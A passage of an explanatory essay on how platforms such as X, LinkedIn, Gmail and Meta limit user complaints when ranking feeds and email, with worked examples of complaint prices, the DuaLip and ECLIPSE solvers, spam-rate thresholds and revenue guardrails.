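Social Media Today gives the same four negative weights, rounded to whole numbers. The August code also has more predictions than the fifteen in X's earlier description; *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, counts about sixty.

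A 0.1% chance of a report takes 0.001 × 234 = 0.234 off a post's score. A like adds at most 0.5, so a 47% chance of a like would offset this (0.234 ÷ 0.5 = 0.468). So would a 4.7% chance of a reply or a 1.2% chance that the user copies the link. A post that provokes replies can therefore stay near the top with a predicted report rate that would push a post people merely like down the feed.

X's formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will respond in some way, not by the number of likes or reports a post has already received. After the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this, Antipov reports. Coordinated reports therefore don't each take 234 points off a post's score, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that they could still affect the feed in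 other ways, for example through the data that X uses to train its models.

The comment also explains why the weight is so large. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a typical post has a 2% chance of a like, its chance of a report is below 0.002%. The chance of a like adds 0.01 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts less than 0.005, so reports matter less than half as much as likes for a typical post, even with a weight 468 times as large. Reports outweigh likes only for unusual posts. A post with a 0.1% chance of a report is at least 50 times as likely to be reported as the typical post. With a weight of −0.5, that post would lose only 0.0005, and the prediction would barely affect the ranking.

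But 468 is right in one sense. If the predictions are accurate, ranking by this score gives up as many as 468 expected likes across the feed to avoid one expected report, other things being equal. This is a complaint price, the same quantity as μ, with engagement measured in likes. X's score also counts other kinds of engagement, so the price can also be stated as about 47 replies or 12 copied links per report.

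The weights don't reliably show how seriously X takes each kind of complaint. A mute counts for almost twice as much as a block, although blocking someone is more drastic. The weights also compensate for how often people do each thing, so the order could reflect rarity as much as severity.

X also adjusts each post's score after adding up its terms. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X maps the score to a narrow band just above zero, which ranks the post below every post with a positive total but doesn't remove it. X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so a post from a followed account can have more predicted complaints and still rank as high. For example, suppose two posts each earn 0.30 from positive responses, and the one from an account the user doesn't follow has no predicted complaints. The post from the followed account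 can have up to a 0.032% chance of a report and still rank at least as high.

### When the weights change

None of these accounts of X's code describes a limit on total complaints. The penalties stay fixed between edits, but X edits them often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who follows each release, lists the weight on "not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 at the start of December. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10%, and the last is almost exactly 5%. These round percentages look more like manual adjustments than the output of an optimisation, though X may have tested each one in experiments.

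Overall, the weight on "not interested" grew by 29%, but the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. As a result, it now takes 79 likes to offset one "not interested", down from 86. It takes about 14 new follows, up from about 11, because the weight on a follow stayed at 4. The weight on reports didn't change, so the number of likes needed to offset one report fell from 468 to about 331, and a 0.1% chance of a report now cancels a 33% chance of a like. Whether X has become stricter about complaints since August therefore depends on which kind of engagement they are compared with.

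When Twitter, now X, published an earlier version of its code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms tend to adjust their ranking weights often and that Twitter had already updated its published file once. The published weights don't show why engineers raise a penalty. If they raise it whenever complaints exceed an internal target, they are enforcing a limit by hand, and the feed will behave much like one with a calculated price that updates every few weeks. If they raise it because an experiment showed that a higher penalty increased retention, there is no limit, and complaints could settle at any level.

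LinkedIn's feed is a smaller example. The weight on creators' interests that Tu and colleagues described in 2019 corresponds to a particular guarantee to creators only for the users and posts the feed had at the time. As those change, LinkedIn would have to retune the weight to keep the same guarantee.

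## Computing the plan for hundreds of millions of users

A network with 100 million users and 10,000 items has a trillion serving probabilities, one for each user-item pair. Storing them at eight bytes each would take eight terabytes. The plan would also go out of date within hours, because people keep posting new items and every click changes the predictions. A company therefore can't calculate the whole plan once and look up x_ui when a user arrives.

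The complaint price μ gives a way around this, because it is the only number that the company needs to calculate in advance.

### Solving for a sample

Basu and colleagues divide the work into two stages. In the first, the company takes a sample of users, as large as its software can handle, and solves the quadratic program for them. The complaint limit has to shrink in proportion to the sample, so a sample of 1% of users gets 1% of the allowed complaints. The company then discards the sample's serving probabilities and keeps only μ.

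The second stage runs when a user visits, whether or not that user was in the sample. The system makes fresh predictions for the items available then and uses μ to convert those predictions into serving probabilities. Email doesn't depend on a visit, so the system can run this stage for everyone in one batch.

This way, the plan can include an item posted five minutes ago, since the system needs only its engagement and complaint probabilities. But μ stays accurate only while users and items resemble those in the sample.

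### From a price to a feed

Suppose a user's feed has room for two of four candidate items. The price is 5, the weight γ on the squared term is 0.1, and there is no existing plan to stay close to (every q_ui is 0).

| Item | Engagement probability | Complaint probability | Score (p − 5r) | Serving probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.010 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
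| 3 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0 |

The system first sorts the items by score. Serving probabilities never rise further down the list, so the system always shows a group of items at the top, sometimes shows the next group, and never shows the rest. To find where each group ends, it tries the possible divisions in turn. For each one, it calculates the value of the user's multiplier, ν_u, that would make the probabilities add up to 2, and checks whether the resulting probabilities fit the division.

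If the system guesses that items 1, 2 and 3 all have probabilities between 0 and 1, ν_u is (0.28 + 0.19 + 0.17 − 0.2) ÷ 3, or about 0.147. Item 1 would then have a probability of (0.28 − 0.147) ÷ 0.1 = 1.33, so the guess is wrong. If it guesses that item 1 always appears, items 2 and 3 share the other place, and ν_u is (0.19 + 0.17 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.13. Item 2 gets (0.19 − 0.13) ÷ 0.1 = 0.6 and item 3 gets 0.4. The same formula gives a value above 1 for item 1 and below 0 for item 4, which is consistent with always showing item 1 and never showing item 4, so the search ends. At a price of zero, item 2 would have appeared on 70% of visits and item 3 on 30%.

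For 100 candidates there are 5,050 possible divisions, which a computer can check quickly.

The same calculation can be described more generally as a projection, which finds the permitted plan closest to a given set of numbers. Dividing the four scores by γ gives 2.8, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.0. These can't be probabilities, so the system picks the permitted plan closest to them in straight-line distance, which is again 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Projection also works with other rules about a single user, such as a maximum number of advertisements, because a new rule only changes which plans are permitted. With such rules, the system may have to solve a small quadratic program at each visit, but Basu and colleagues note that earlier filters have usually cut the candidates to a manageable number.

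### How accurate the price is

LinkedIn's older software could solve the first stage for about 10,000 variables, enough for 100 users with 100 candidate items each. To handle larger samples, Basu and colleagues used operator splitting, which breaks a hard problem into two easier steps and alternates between them. Here it solves for the multipliers, which can't be negative. The first step solves a set of linear equations for multipliers close to the previous ones, without requiring them to be non-negative. The second step replaces any negative result with zero. The method keeps a running record of the difference between the two steps' results, uses it to adjust the next round, and stops when the two results almost match.

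On one machine with 64 GB of memory, a problem with a million variables took 14,135 rounds and 38.87 minutes. Basu and colleagues timed individual rounds for larger problems and estimated that ten million variables would take about three days and a hundred million about a year, assuming that the number of rounds grows in proportion to the size of the problem. A million variables covers only 10,000 users with 100 items each, so the company still had to rely on a sample.

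They tested how much the larger sample helped on their email problem, which is to send as few emails as possible, with one weight on complaints and another on page views.

| Method | Complaint price | Variance | Standard deviation as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, about 10,000 variables | 101.11 | 16,401 | 127% |
| Operator splitting, about a million variables | 15.85 | 40.04 | 40% |
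| The same, with the best correction | 12.02 | 11.73 | 28% |

The old method's multiplier for complaints was almost useless, but its multiplier for page views was good: 121.14, with a standard deviation of about 3, compared with a final value of 120.11. This is probably because a few unusual users have a large effect on the complaint multiplier, and a small sample can easily include too many or too few of them. Basu and colleagues found odd peaks in the predictions for the emails that occurred least often in their data.

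Averaging predictions over all users is much easier than optimising for all of them, so the corrections use population averages to adjust the sample. If the average complaint probability is 0.005 in the whole population but 0.004 in the sample, the best correction multiplies every complaint probability in the sample by 1.25. The other two corrections add a constant to each prediction, and one of them also matches how the predictions vary together. Multiplying may work better because it can't make a small probability negative. Most of the improvement came from the larger sample, which cut the variance about 400-fold. The best correction cut it by a further factor of 3.4.

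A wrong price changes which emails are sent. If we ignore the squared term, then at the old prices an email with a 1% chance of a complaint would need a 1.66% chance of a page view to be worth sending. At the final prices it would need only 0.93%, so the old system would have held back many emails that the limit allowed.

The earlier feed example shows the effect on complaints more clearly, with 100,000 users like A, 100,000 like B and γ = 0.05. The limit is 3,000 complaints and the correct price is 4.4.

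| Error in the price | Expected complaints | Expected engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct price | 4,375 | 54,250 |
| 28% too low | 3,770 | 53,524 |
| None | 3,000 | 52,600 |
| 28% too high | 2,500 | 52,000 |
| Twice the correct price | 1,847 | 47,920 |

An error of 28%, which is typical of the best email estimate, could thus push complaints 26% over the limit. If the penalty on complaints is too low, users see more items that annoy them. If it is too high, the company loses engagement to avoid complaints it had decided to accept.

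### Solving for every user at once

Four years later, *ECLIPSE* (Basu, Ghoting and colleagues, 2020) described a LinkedIn solver that can work without the sample. It uses ridge-regularised dual ascent. The ridge term is a squared term like the one in the 2016 paper, but it penalises the size of each serving probability instead of its distance from an existing plan. In dual ascent, the solver searches for the right prices and calculates the plan from them.

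The solver starts with a guess at the penalty on complaints, uses projection to calculate every user's plan under that penalty, and adds up the expected complaints. If the total is over the limit, it raises the penalty, and if the total is under, it lowers the penalty, though never below zero. It then repeats the calculation with the new penalty.

In the feed example, with the 2016 version of the squared term, everyone sees item 1 at a price of zero, and there are 5,000 expected complaints, 2,000 over the limit. If the solver adds 0.001 to the price for each excess complaint, the next price is 2, which leads to 4,500 complaints. The next three prices are 3.5, 4.06 and 4.27, which lead to 3,563, 3,211 and 3,079 complaints, and the price continues towards 4.4. LinkedIn's solver uses an accelerated version of this method that also takes its previous steps into account.

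Without the squared term, the solver could keep jumping from one side of the limit to the other. Below some value of γ, the solution is the same as the linear program's, but a very small γ forces the solver to take smaller steps.

With only one limit, bisection is simpler than dual ascent. Raising the penalty on complaints never increases the number of complaints, so the company could repeatedly halve the range that contains the correct penalty. Ten passes through the users would narrow that range about a thousandfold. Dual ascent is more useful when there are thousands of limits, each with its own penalty.

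The computation also divides easily among many machines. Each machine holds the data for some of the users and calculates their plans. The rules that apply to a single user, such as probabilities adding up to 1, are part of the projection, so each machine can apply them on its own. Users affect one another only through the shared limits. Each machine therefore sends a coordinating machine its total for each shared limit and gets back the updated Lagrange multipliers. With a single complaint limit, each machine sends one total and receives one multiplier per round, however many users there are.

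In their slides on ECLIPSE, Basu and colleagues report solving a problem with a trillion variables within 12 hours on a cluster with up to 800 worker processes. An outside survey, *First-Order Methods for Linear Programming* (2024), notes that the number of steps grows in inverse proportion to the error allowed, so halving the error can double the steps needed.

Ramanath, Keerthi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Vertex-Oriented Polytopic Projection for Web-scale Applications*, found that projection took 74% of ECLIPSE's time. They also found a shortcut that relies on few users needing a random draw. Even with the squared term, a user is certain to see the top-scoring item if its score exceeds the second-best by at least γ. In their tests on job recommendations, this was true of 45% of users with γ at 1 and 97% with γ at 0.01.

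The DuaLip solver checks the best single item first and considers mixtures only if that fails. It solved an email problem with a billion variables in 27 minutes, compared with four hours for ECLIPSE and more than 24 hours for a general-purpose solver. For a matching problem with a trillion variables, the time fell from 11.9 hours to 2.6 hours. The email problem is similar to the complaint-limited model because it maximises visits to the site while limiting unsubscribes.

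### What the GPU version speeds up

DuaLip originally ran on clusters of ordinary processors. Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues rewrote it for GPUs, the chips also used to train neural networks, and report in *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (2026) that the new version is at least ten times faster. It uses PyTorch software, and the PyTorch project gives the conflict between clicks and complaints as an example of the problems DuaLip is meant to solve.

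The evidence for the speed-up is the average time for one round of dual ascent on artificial matching problems with 10,000 items.

| Users | Old version | New version, fewest GPUs tested | New version, four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 2.46 seconds | 0.27 (one GPU) | 0.07 |
| 50 million | 3.44 seconds | 0.27 (two GPUs) | 0.13 |
| 75 million | 2.63 seconds | 0.43 (two GPUs) | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 3.33 seconds | 0.37 (three GPUs) | 0.27 |

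The new version is 12 to 35 times faster with four GPUs and 6 to 13 times faster with the fewest GPUs tested, so whether it is "at least ten" times faster depends on the hardware. Both versions make nearly the same progress in each round, so faster rounds lead to faster solutions. These figures measure time, not cost or the quality of the plans.

Dexter and colleagues also made the search more efficient. Their solver starts with a large γ, which allows big steps, and reduces it as the prices settle. It also rescales the limits so that a limit with very large numbers doesn't slow progress on the rest.

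DuaLip isn't the fastest GPU solver for every problem. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters*, a follow-up by Rahmattalabi, Dexter and colleagues (2026), compares it with a rival solver, D-PDLP. With 50 million users and eight GPUs, D-PDLP took 4.5 seconds and DuaLip took 21 minutes. This was partly because DuaLip ran a fixed 60,000 rounds, while D-PDLP stopped once it was accurate enough. With 100 million users, D-PDLP ran out of memory and DuaLip finished in 41 minutes. The paper reports that the two solvers reach the same optimum, but the totals it lists for DuaLip are almost 3% worse, perhaps because they include the squared penalty.

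They also prefer DuaLip for its stability. A company solves these problems repeatedly, often daily, and the squared term bounds how much the plan can change between runs.

### A deployment to 850 million members

*Using linear programs to generate effective recommendations* (Selvaraj, Gupta and colleagues) reports that DuaLip runs several very large recommender systems at LinkedIn. *Optimizing for Member Value in an Edge Building Marketplace* (Acharya, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail one that suggests people to connect with. The aim was to get more invitations to members who rarely visit, so the program guarantees each of them a minimum expected number. This minimum replaces the limit on complaints, but the calculation is otherwise the same, with a separate dual variable for each inactive member.

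The team first solved the problem for a sample of 300,000 inactive members and gave each of the others the average price of the 5,000 most similar members in the sample. Too few members ended up with a price above zero, and invitations accepted by inactive members rose by only 0.1%. A sample can give a reasonable estimate of one price that everyone shares, as in the email experiment, but it contains much less information about the individual prices of members outside it.

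To cover more members, the team had also tried running the program daily and keeping the highest price each member had ever received. After about ten days, more than half the inactive members had higher scores than any active member. The suggestions filled up with people who seldom used the site, and accepted invitations fell in every group.

The team then improved DuaLip enough to solve the full problem every day in under six hours. The system stores one number for each inactive member and looks it up when someone visits. The whole ranking step takes a few tens of milliseconds.

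The first live test of the full solution also went wrong. Invitations to inactive members rose by as much as 900%, while the acceptance rate for active members fell by as much as 30%. The program capped the expected number of inactive members in each viewer's suggestions at 5 or 10. A tight cap raises the prices because it makes the guaranteed invitations harder to deliver. But the live system ranked people by price-adjusted scores and skipped the projection, the step that applies the cap. The cap therefore raised the prices without limiting how many inactive members were shown, and viewers saw more of them.

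Raising the cap to 20 lowered the prices. In the final test, accepted invitations rose by 2% to 5% in the two groups of inactive members, with no significant change overall. LinkedIn extended the system to almost all of its 850 million members. A feed with a complaint limit could have a similar problem. If it calculates a price for a plan that uses random draws but then shows the highest-scoring items, the number of complaints can differ from the planned number.

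### Correcting the price between runs

Even if a company recalculates the price daily, the price can be wrong for hours. DuaLip lets users start a new run from an earlier set of prices, which saves time (LinkedIn, 2022). A company can also adjust the price continuously, based on the complaints it receives.

Research on online allocation, where a system has to make each decision before it knows what requests will come next, provides a simple rule. In *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* (2020), each shared resource has a price that goes up after a request uses more than the target amount and down after one uses less. For complaints, the most basic version is:

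new μ = max(0, μ + η × (observed complaints − target))

The step size, η, is the amount the price changes for each complaint above or below the target. Suppose the target is 125 complaints an hour, the price is 4.4 and η is 0.01. An hour with 150 complaints raises the price to 4.65, and an hour with 100 lowers it to 4.15. Dual ascent makes the same correction using predicted complaints. Using real complaints instead can also offset some of the error when the predictions are too low or too high on average.

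*Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2024) presents the update as a compromise between closing the gap and staying near the previous price. A large step corrects errors quickly but also reacts to random variation. If complaints are independent, an hourly count with an average of 125 will typically vary by about 11, which moves the price by 0.11 even when the underlying rate has not changed. Complaints also arrive some time after the system chooses the items that cause them, so a large step can raise the price again before the previous increase has had time to affect the count.

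Advertising systems use similar rules to spread a campaign's budget over time. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a version that multiplies the price instead of adding to it, which keeps the price positive. It also shows that taking past gaps into account makes the rule equivalent to a PID controller, a common feedback method that responds to the current gap, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing.

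The complaint target can vary by hour. If most people use the feed in the evening, a constant target would raise the penalty on complaints every evening and lower it overnight, so the same user would get a more cautious feed at 8 p.m. than at 4 a.m. The method in *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* (2023) instead follows a schedule of targets, which a company could base on its usual traffic.

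A complaint limit is harder to enforce than an advertising budget. The system can stop showing an advertisement when its campaign runs out of money, but a feed that has reached its daily complaint limit still has to show something to the next visitor. Even the least annoying item may draw another complaint.

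## How the limit is set, and which side of the trade-off is guaranteed

Basu and colleagues can find the best plan for any complaint limit, but they take the limit, R, as given. R can come from the number of complaints a service already gets, a point the company chooses on the trade-off curve, or a rule that someone else imposes. A company can instead limit the engagement it is willing to lose, which leaves the number of complaints without a set limit.

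### Starting from today's complaints

The easiest way to set R is to estimate how many complaints the current feed causes and allow some change from there. Suppose the current feed shows users A and B each of their two items half the time. Expected engagement is then 0.485, and expected complaints are 0.0295. With R set to 0.0295, the best plan raises expected engagement to about 0.525, an 8% increase with the same expected complaints. A limit at the current level is always feasible, because the current feed already meets it.

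The drawback is that a feed which constantly annoys people gets a generous limit. Also, if each of ten launches may raise complaints by 1% over the level just before it, total complaints can rise by more than 10%. Measuring every launch against the complaint level on the same starting date would prevent this.

*Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System* (Wei, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for LinkedIn's marketing email that replaces a fixed penalty on predicted unsubscribes with a weekly cap on their total. Within the cap, the new system maximises the long-term value of the sales and enquiries that the emails lead to. The team compared it with the old system in a live test, and also tried the old system with a wider audience.

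| Change from the old system | Emails sent | Unsubscribes | Expected one-year value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, wider audience | +9.42% | +8.08% | No significant change |
| New system | +8.44% | +1.52% | +2.16% |

Unsubscribes per email fell by about 6% under the new system. The cap may not explain all of this, since the new system also predicted long-term value better. Total unsubscribes still rose slightly, so either the cap was a little above the old level or the system exceeded it. In case the system exceeds the cap, Wei and colleagues suggest a controller that compares actual unsubscribes with the cap and adjusts the cap given to the optimiser.

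### Choosing a point on the curve

A company that has calculated the trade-off curve can see how much engagement it would give up at each limit before choosing one. In the two-user example, the curve has a corner at R = 0.025, where any penalty per complaint from 1.2 to 6.25 leads to the same plan. Managers who disagree about the exact penalty would still choose the same limit if their values all fall within that range.

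With millions of different users, the curve has no such obvious corner, so managers have to judge whether, say, 10% fewer complaints are worth 1% less engagement.

The curve also leaves out anything that happens after the visit. To find out whether fewer complaints bring people back, a company would have to test several limits for weeks or months. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, Microsoft's search engine Bing evaluates its experiments with a broader measure that weighs revenue against user experience, including sessions per user. Using revenue alone could lead Bing to cover the site with advertisements.

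A limit that a company chooses this way serves the company's long-term goals. If tests showed that users would put up with twice as many complaints without leaving, the same method would produce a looser limit.

### LinkedIn's cut in email

By 2015 LinkedIn was notorious for sending too much email. Fortune (2015) pointed out that a search for "LinkedIn email" mostly turned up advice on how to stop it. In July the company announced that it had cut its emails by 40% and that complaints had already halved, according to the statement quoted in Word to the Wise's *LinkedIn addresses frequency issues*. Some of the reduction came from combining messages, so that people who had been getting a stream of requests to connect would now get one weekly digest, according to The Independent's *LinkedIn responds to complaints about too many emails*. Social Media Today reported that by November emails were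 down by more than 50% and complaints by 65%.

Most of the fall in complaints came from sending fewer emails. Complaints per email were down by only a sixth in July (0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83) and by about 30% in November.

LinkedIn's first cut removed 40 of every 100 emails and 50 of every 100 complaints, or 1.25 percentage points of complaints per point of email. The second removed about 10 more of the original 100 emails and 15 more of the original 100 complaints, or 1.5 points per point. If LinkedIn had removed the most annoying emails first, the second cut should have helped less than the first. The figures are rounded, and part of the second drop may be a delayed effect of the first cut, but there is no sign that LinkedIn was running out of email worth cutting.

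The November announcement also introduced a system called Air Traffic Controller, with daily and monthly limits on emails. The Next Web's *LinkedIn is working harder to send you less email* (2015) adds that the system could detect when members were logged in, so LinkedIn wouldn't email them about things they were probably already seeing.

### Sending as few emails as possible

*Email Volume Optimization at LinkedIn* (2016) also treats the problem as an optimisation, weighing the benefits of sending emails against the costs, and describes an algorithm that the company tested on live users. LinkedIn's researchers argue that sending too many messages makes each one less effective and damages the brand. The version that Basu and colleagues used for their experiment minimises the number of emails, with a limit on each side of the trade-off.

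| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Σ x_ui, over all users and emails | Expected number of emails |
| Subject to | Σ x_ui r_ui ≤ R | Expected complaints stay within a ceiling |
| | Σ x_ui v_ui ≥ V | Expected page views reach a floor |
| | 0 ≤ x_ui ≤ 1 | Each x_ui is the probability of sending an email |

Here v_ui is the chance that email i leads user u to view a page. Unlike the basic feed model, this one lets the system send a user nothing, so without the floor on page views, the best plan would be to send no email.

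The two limits can interact in an unexpected way. Suppose a network has a million emails of each of these types ready to send, and V is 380,000 page views.

| Email | Chance of a page view | Chance of a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to connect | 20% | 0.10% |
| Job alert | 12% | 0.04% |
| Group update | 10% | 0.30% |
| News summary | 4% | 0.05% |

With no ceiling on complaints, the system sends all the invitations and job alerts and 600,000 group updates, for a total of 2.6 million emails and 3,200 complaints. With a ceiling of 2,850, it replaces 200,000 of the group updates with 500,000 news summaries. It takes more of these milder emails to produce the same page views, so the total rises to 2.9 million. At the lowest feasible ceiling, 2,500, the total is 3.2 million. Avoiding each complaint requires about 857 extra emails.

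A stricter complaint limit can mean more email when the number of page views is fixed, partly because the model assumes that an email is equally annoying however many others the user gets. If complaints per email rise with volume, as LinkedIn's figures from 2015 suggest they might, the extra news summaries would cause more complaints than predicted.

Gupta and Liang (2020), in the LinkedIn patent *Active user message diet*, replace page views with a floor on members' activity. Their formula for the chance that member u is active is:

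a_u = w_u0 + w_u1 n_1 + w_u2 n_2 + … + w_uT n_T

Each n is the number of messages of one type, and each w after the first is the extra chance of activity from one more message of that type. The first term, w_u0, is the chance that the member visits without any messages, so the formula credits messages only with the visits they add. Counting page views, by contrast, can credit an email with a visit the member would have made anyway. The formula for complaints, which the patent defines as unsubscribes and spam reports, has no starting term because members can't complain about emails they didn't receive.

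In 2017 LinkedIn's researchers extended their model to site-wide measures such as the number of active users, according to *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (2020). Later LinkedIn systems constrained volume instead of minimising it. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) maximises visits subject to a minimum number of clicks and a maximum number of notifications. The system that Wei and colleagues describe, which handles only marketing email, sets a maximum number of emails per member and a minimum number for each of two groups of products. The minimums guarantee LinkedIn's marketing teams a certain amount of email.

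*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, also uses the more recent form. It presents message allocation as maximising predicted value within a cost budget. Each user and channel has a cap, and each campaign can have both a minimum and a maximum.

### Gmail's limit on spam reports

Email senders also face limits they don't choose. Google's rules for bulk senders took effect in February 2024 and apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must keep their spam rate below 0.3%, and Google advises them to stay below 0.1%. The spam rate, which Google calculates daily, is the share of messages in active users' inboxes that those users mark as spam. Yahoo uses the same 0.3% threshold. Microsoft's rules for Outlook.com, in force since May 2025, require bulk senders to authenticate their messages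 but set no numerical limit on complaints.

Google's enforcement has become stricter. Since June 2024, a sender with a complaint rate above 0.3% has been unable to get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that threshold for seven days in a row. A high rate also makes Gmail more likely to put the sender's mail in the spam folder. In November 2025, Google began enforcing all its sender rules more strictly, temporarily or permanently rejecting mail that breaks them.

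A maximum rate fits into the same kind of linear program. If r_ui is the chance of a spam report, the constraint is:

Σ x_ui (r_ui − 0.003) ≤ 0

As in a feed with a limit on the complaint rate, harmless messages lower the rate and let a company send more annoying ones, so cutting harmless messages can put it over the threshold. Suppose a company sends a million emails that draw 2,800 spam reports, a rate of 0.28%. If it stops sending 200,000 harmless ones that drew only 200 of those reports, the rate rises to 0.325%, although fewer people complain. LinkedIn's first cut in 2015 halved complaints, but complaints per email fell by only a sixth.

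Google's measure can also give a low rate for a sender with serious problems, because it leaves out mail that went straight to the spam folder. But Google runs the spam button and counts the complaints, so a sender can't meet the threshold by making complaints harder to file.

LinkedIn was under outside pressure long before Google set a numerical limit. Word to the Wise mentions signs in 2015 that Gmail was putting some LinkedIn email in bulk folders, and Digital Trends' *LinkedIn says it has a new plan for cutting email output* notes that a lawsuit by US users over a related matter had cost the company millions of dollars. It is hard to tell how much LinkedIn would have cut its email without this pressure.

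### Limiting lost engagement instead

A company can instead minimise complaints, Σ x_ui r_ui, while keeping engagement, Σ x_ui p_ui, at or above a floor, E. The Lagrange multiplier of this floor, λ, is the number of extra complaints that come with one more unit of engagement. Each item's score is λ p_ui − r_ui, which gives the same ranking as p_ui − r_ui/λ, so λ is 1/μ at the same point on the curve. In the two-user example, an engagement floor of 0.526 gives the same plan as a complaint limit of 0.030, with λ at 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

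Limiting complaints and setting a floor on engagement can trace the same curve, but they differ in whether an improvement raises engagement or reduces complaints. The feed that showed each item half the time was below the curve, with engagement of 0.485 and 0.0295 complaints. Setting the limit at that level of complaints raised engagement by 8%. Setting the floor at that level of engagement would instead cut complaints by 34%, by showing A item 1 on 65% of visits and B only item 2.

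A limit on complaints and a floor on engagement also differ when conditions change. Suppose the company starts by showing item 1 to A and item 2 to B, and uses either a complaint limit of 0.025 or an engagement floor of 0.520.

| | Complaints with the limit | Engagement with the limit | Complaints with the floor | Engagement with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 0.025 | 0.520 | 0.025 | 0.520 |
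| Complaint probabilities double | 0.025 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.520 |
| Engagement probabilities fall by 5% | 0.025 | 0.494 | 0.048 | 0.520 |
| Complaint probabilities halve | 0.025 | 0.550 | 0.0125 | 0.520 |

In the third row, engagement falls by 5%, perhaps because a rival app has launched, but no item has become more annoying. Under the floor, complaints almost double, because the system has to show B item 1 on 91% of visits to make up the lost engagement. Under the limit, B's feed doesn't change and the company loses the 5%.

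The last row shows the opposite case, in which content becomes less annoying. A limit lets the company use the whole improvement to raise engagement, while under a floor the improvement goes to reducing complaints. A company that expected conditions to improve could do more for users with a floor, but complaints could rise if it was wrong.

LinkedIn's email model has both a ceiling and a floor, so the number of emails changes instead. In the example with the ceiling of 2,850, a 10% rise in every complaint probability would raise the number of emails from 2.9 million to about 3.1 million. With a 15% rise, no plan could meet both limits, and the company would have to decide which one to give up.

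### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

In November 2020 the New York Times reported on a Facebook experiment that resembled a floor on engagement. The company had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. It trained a model to predict these answers and lowered the feed ranking of posts predicted to be rated bad.

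The first version reduced the visibility of such posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce how often people visited or how long they spent, and Facebook approved it.

The report describes a decision about one test, which is weaker evidence than a written rule, but a floor at the current number of visits would have produced the same outcome. Under such a floor, the possible reduction in harm depends on how far the existing feed is from the trade-off curve. If a feed already gets as many visits as it can, almost any change that users would welcome for other reasons will push visits below the floor.

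### Meta's revenue limit

A Reuters investigation in November 2025 described a more explicit case at Meta, Facebook's parent company. According to internal documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. A manager wrote that the company had "specific revenue guardrails". Revenue lost by blocking legitimate advertisements by mistake also counted towards the limit, so a less accurate detector would leave less of it for removing scams.

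Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. A projection doesn't stop anyone from exceeding the figure. The manager's message suggests that at least some staff understood it as a constraint, but doesn't show what would have happened if the team had asked to exceed it.

Reuters also reported an internal estimate that about 10% of Meta's revenue in 2024 would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. If that share also applied in 2025, an allowance of 0.15% of revenue would have let Meta remove only about 1.5% of those advertisements, measured by revenue. Stone called the 10% estimate rough and said it was too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements. If the true share were 2%, the allowance would have covered 7.5% of them.

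A limit on lost revenue also doesn't grow with the amount of scam advertising. If scam advertising doubled while total revenue barely changed, the team could remove hardly any more of it than before, and users would see nearly all of the increase.

### Who should choose the limit

There are good practical reasons to let a company choose R. It has the predictions and can test different limits. Complaint counts also depend on the design of the service, so a limit that is strict for one app could be meaningless for another that makes the "hide" option hard to find. Companies also have some commercial reason to be careful. LinkedIn, for example, can no longer email someone who unsubscribes because of an annoying email.

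That reason covers only harm that also hurts the company. Someone who loses money to a scam advertisement may keep using Facebook, and Meta has already been paid for the ad. A company can also raise its own limit whenever engagement falls. If it always does so, users have no more protection than they would under a floor on engagement. Competition also discourages a strict limit, because a company that tightens its limit alone may lose users' time to rivals. An outside rule can apply to all of them at once.

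How the outsider enforces the rule matters as much as the number. If the only sanction is a fine for each complaint over the limit, the rule works like a fixed penalty, and a company will exceed the limit whenever the extra engagement is worth more than the fine. A 2024 Meta document found by Reuters made a similar comparison. It put revenue from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. This trade is harder to make under Gmail's sanction, because messages that don't arrive bring the sender no page views.

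No outside body has Gmail's role for feeds, because the platform itself delivers the posts, designs the complaint buttons and counts the complaints. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks and to undergo independent audits, but it sets no maximum number of complaints. To set one, a regulator would need access to the platform's logs and a definition of a complaint that the platform couldn't change on its own.

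## Whose complaints count: limits for groups and for single users

A regulator with access to the logs and a fixed definition of a complaint would still have to decide whom the limit should protect, because a limit on total complaints does not determine which users get the items they complain about.

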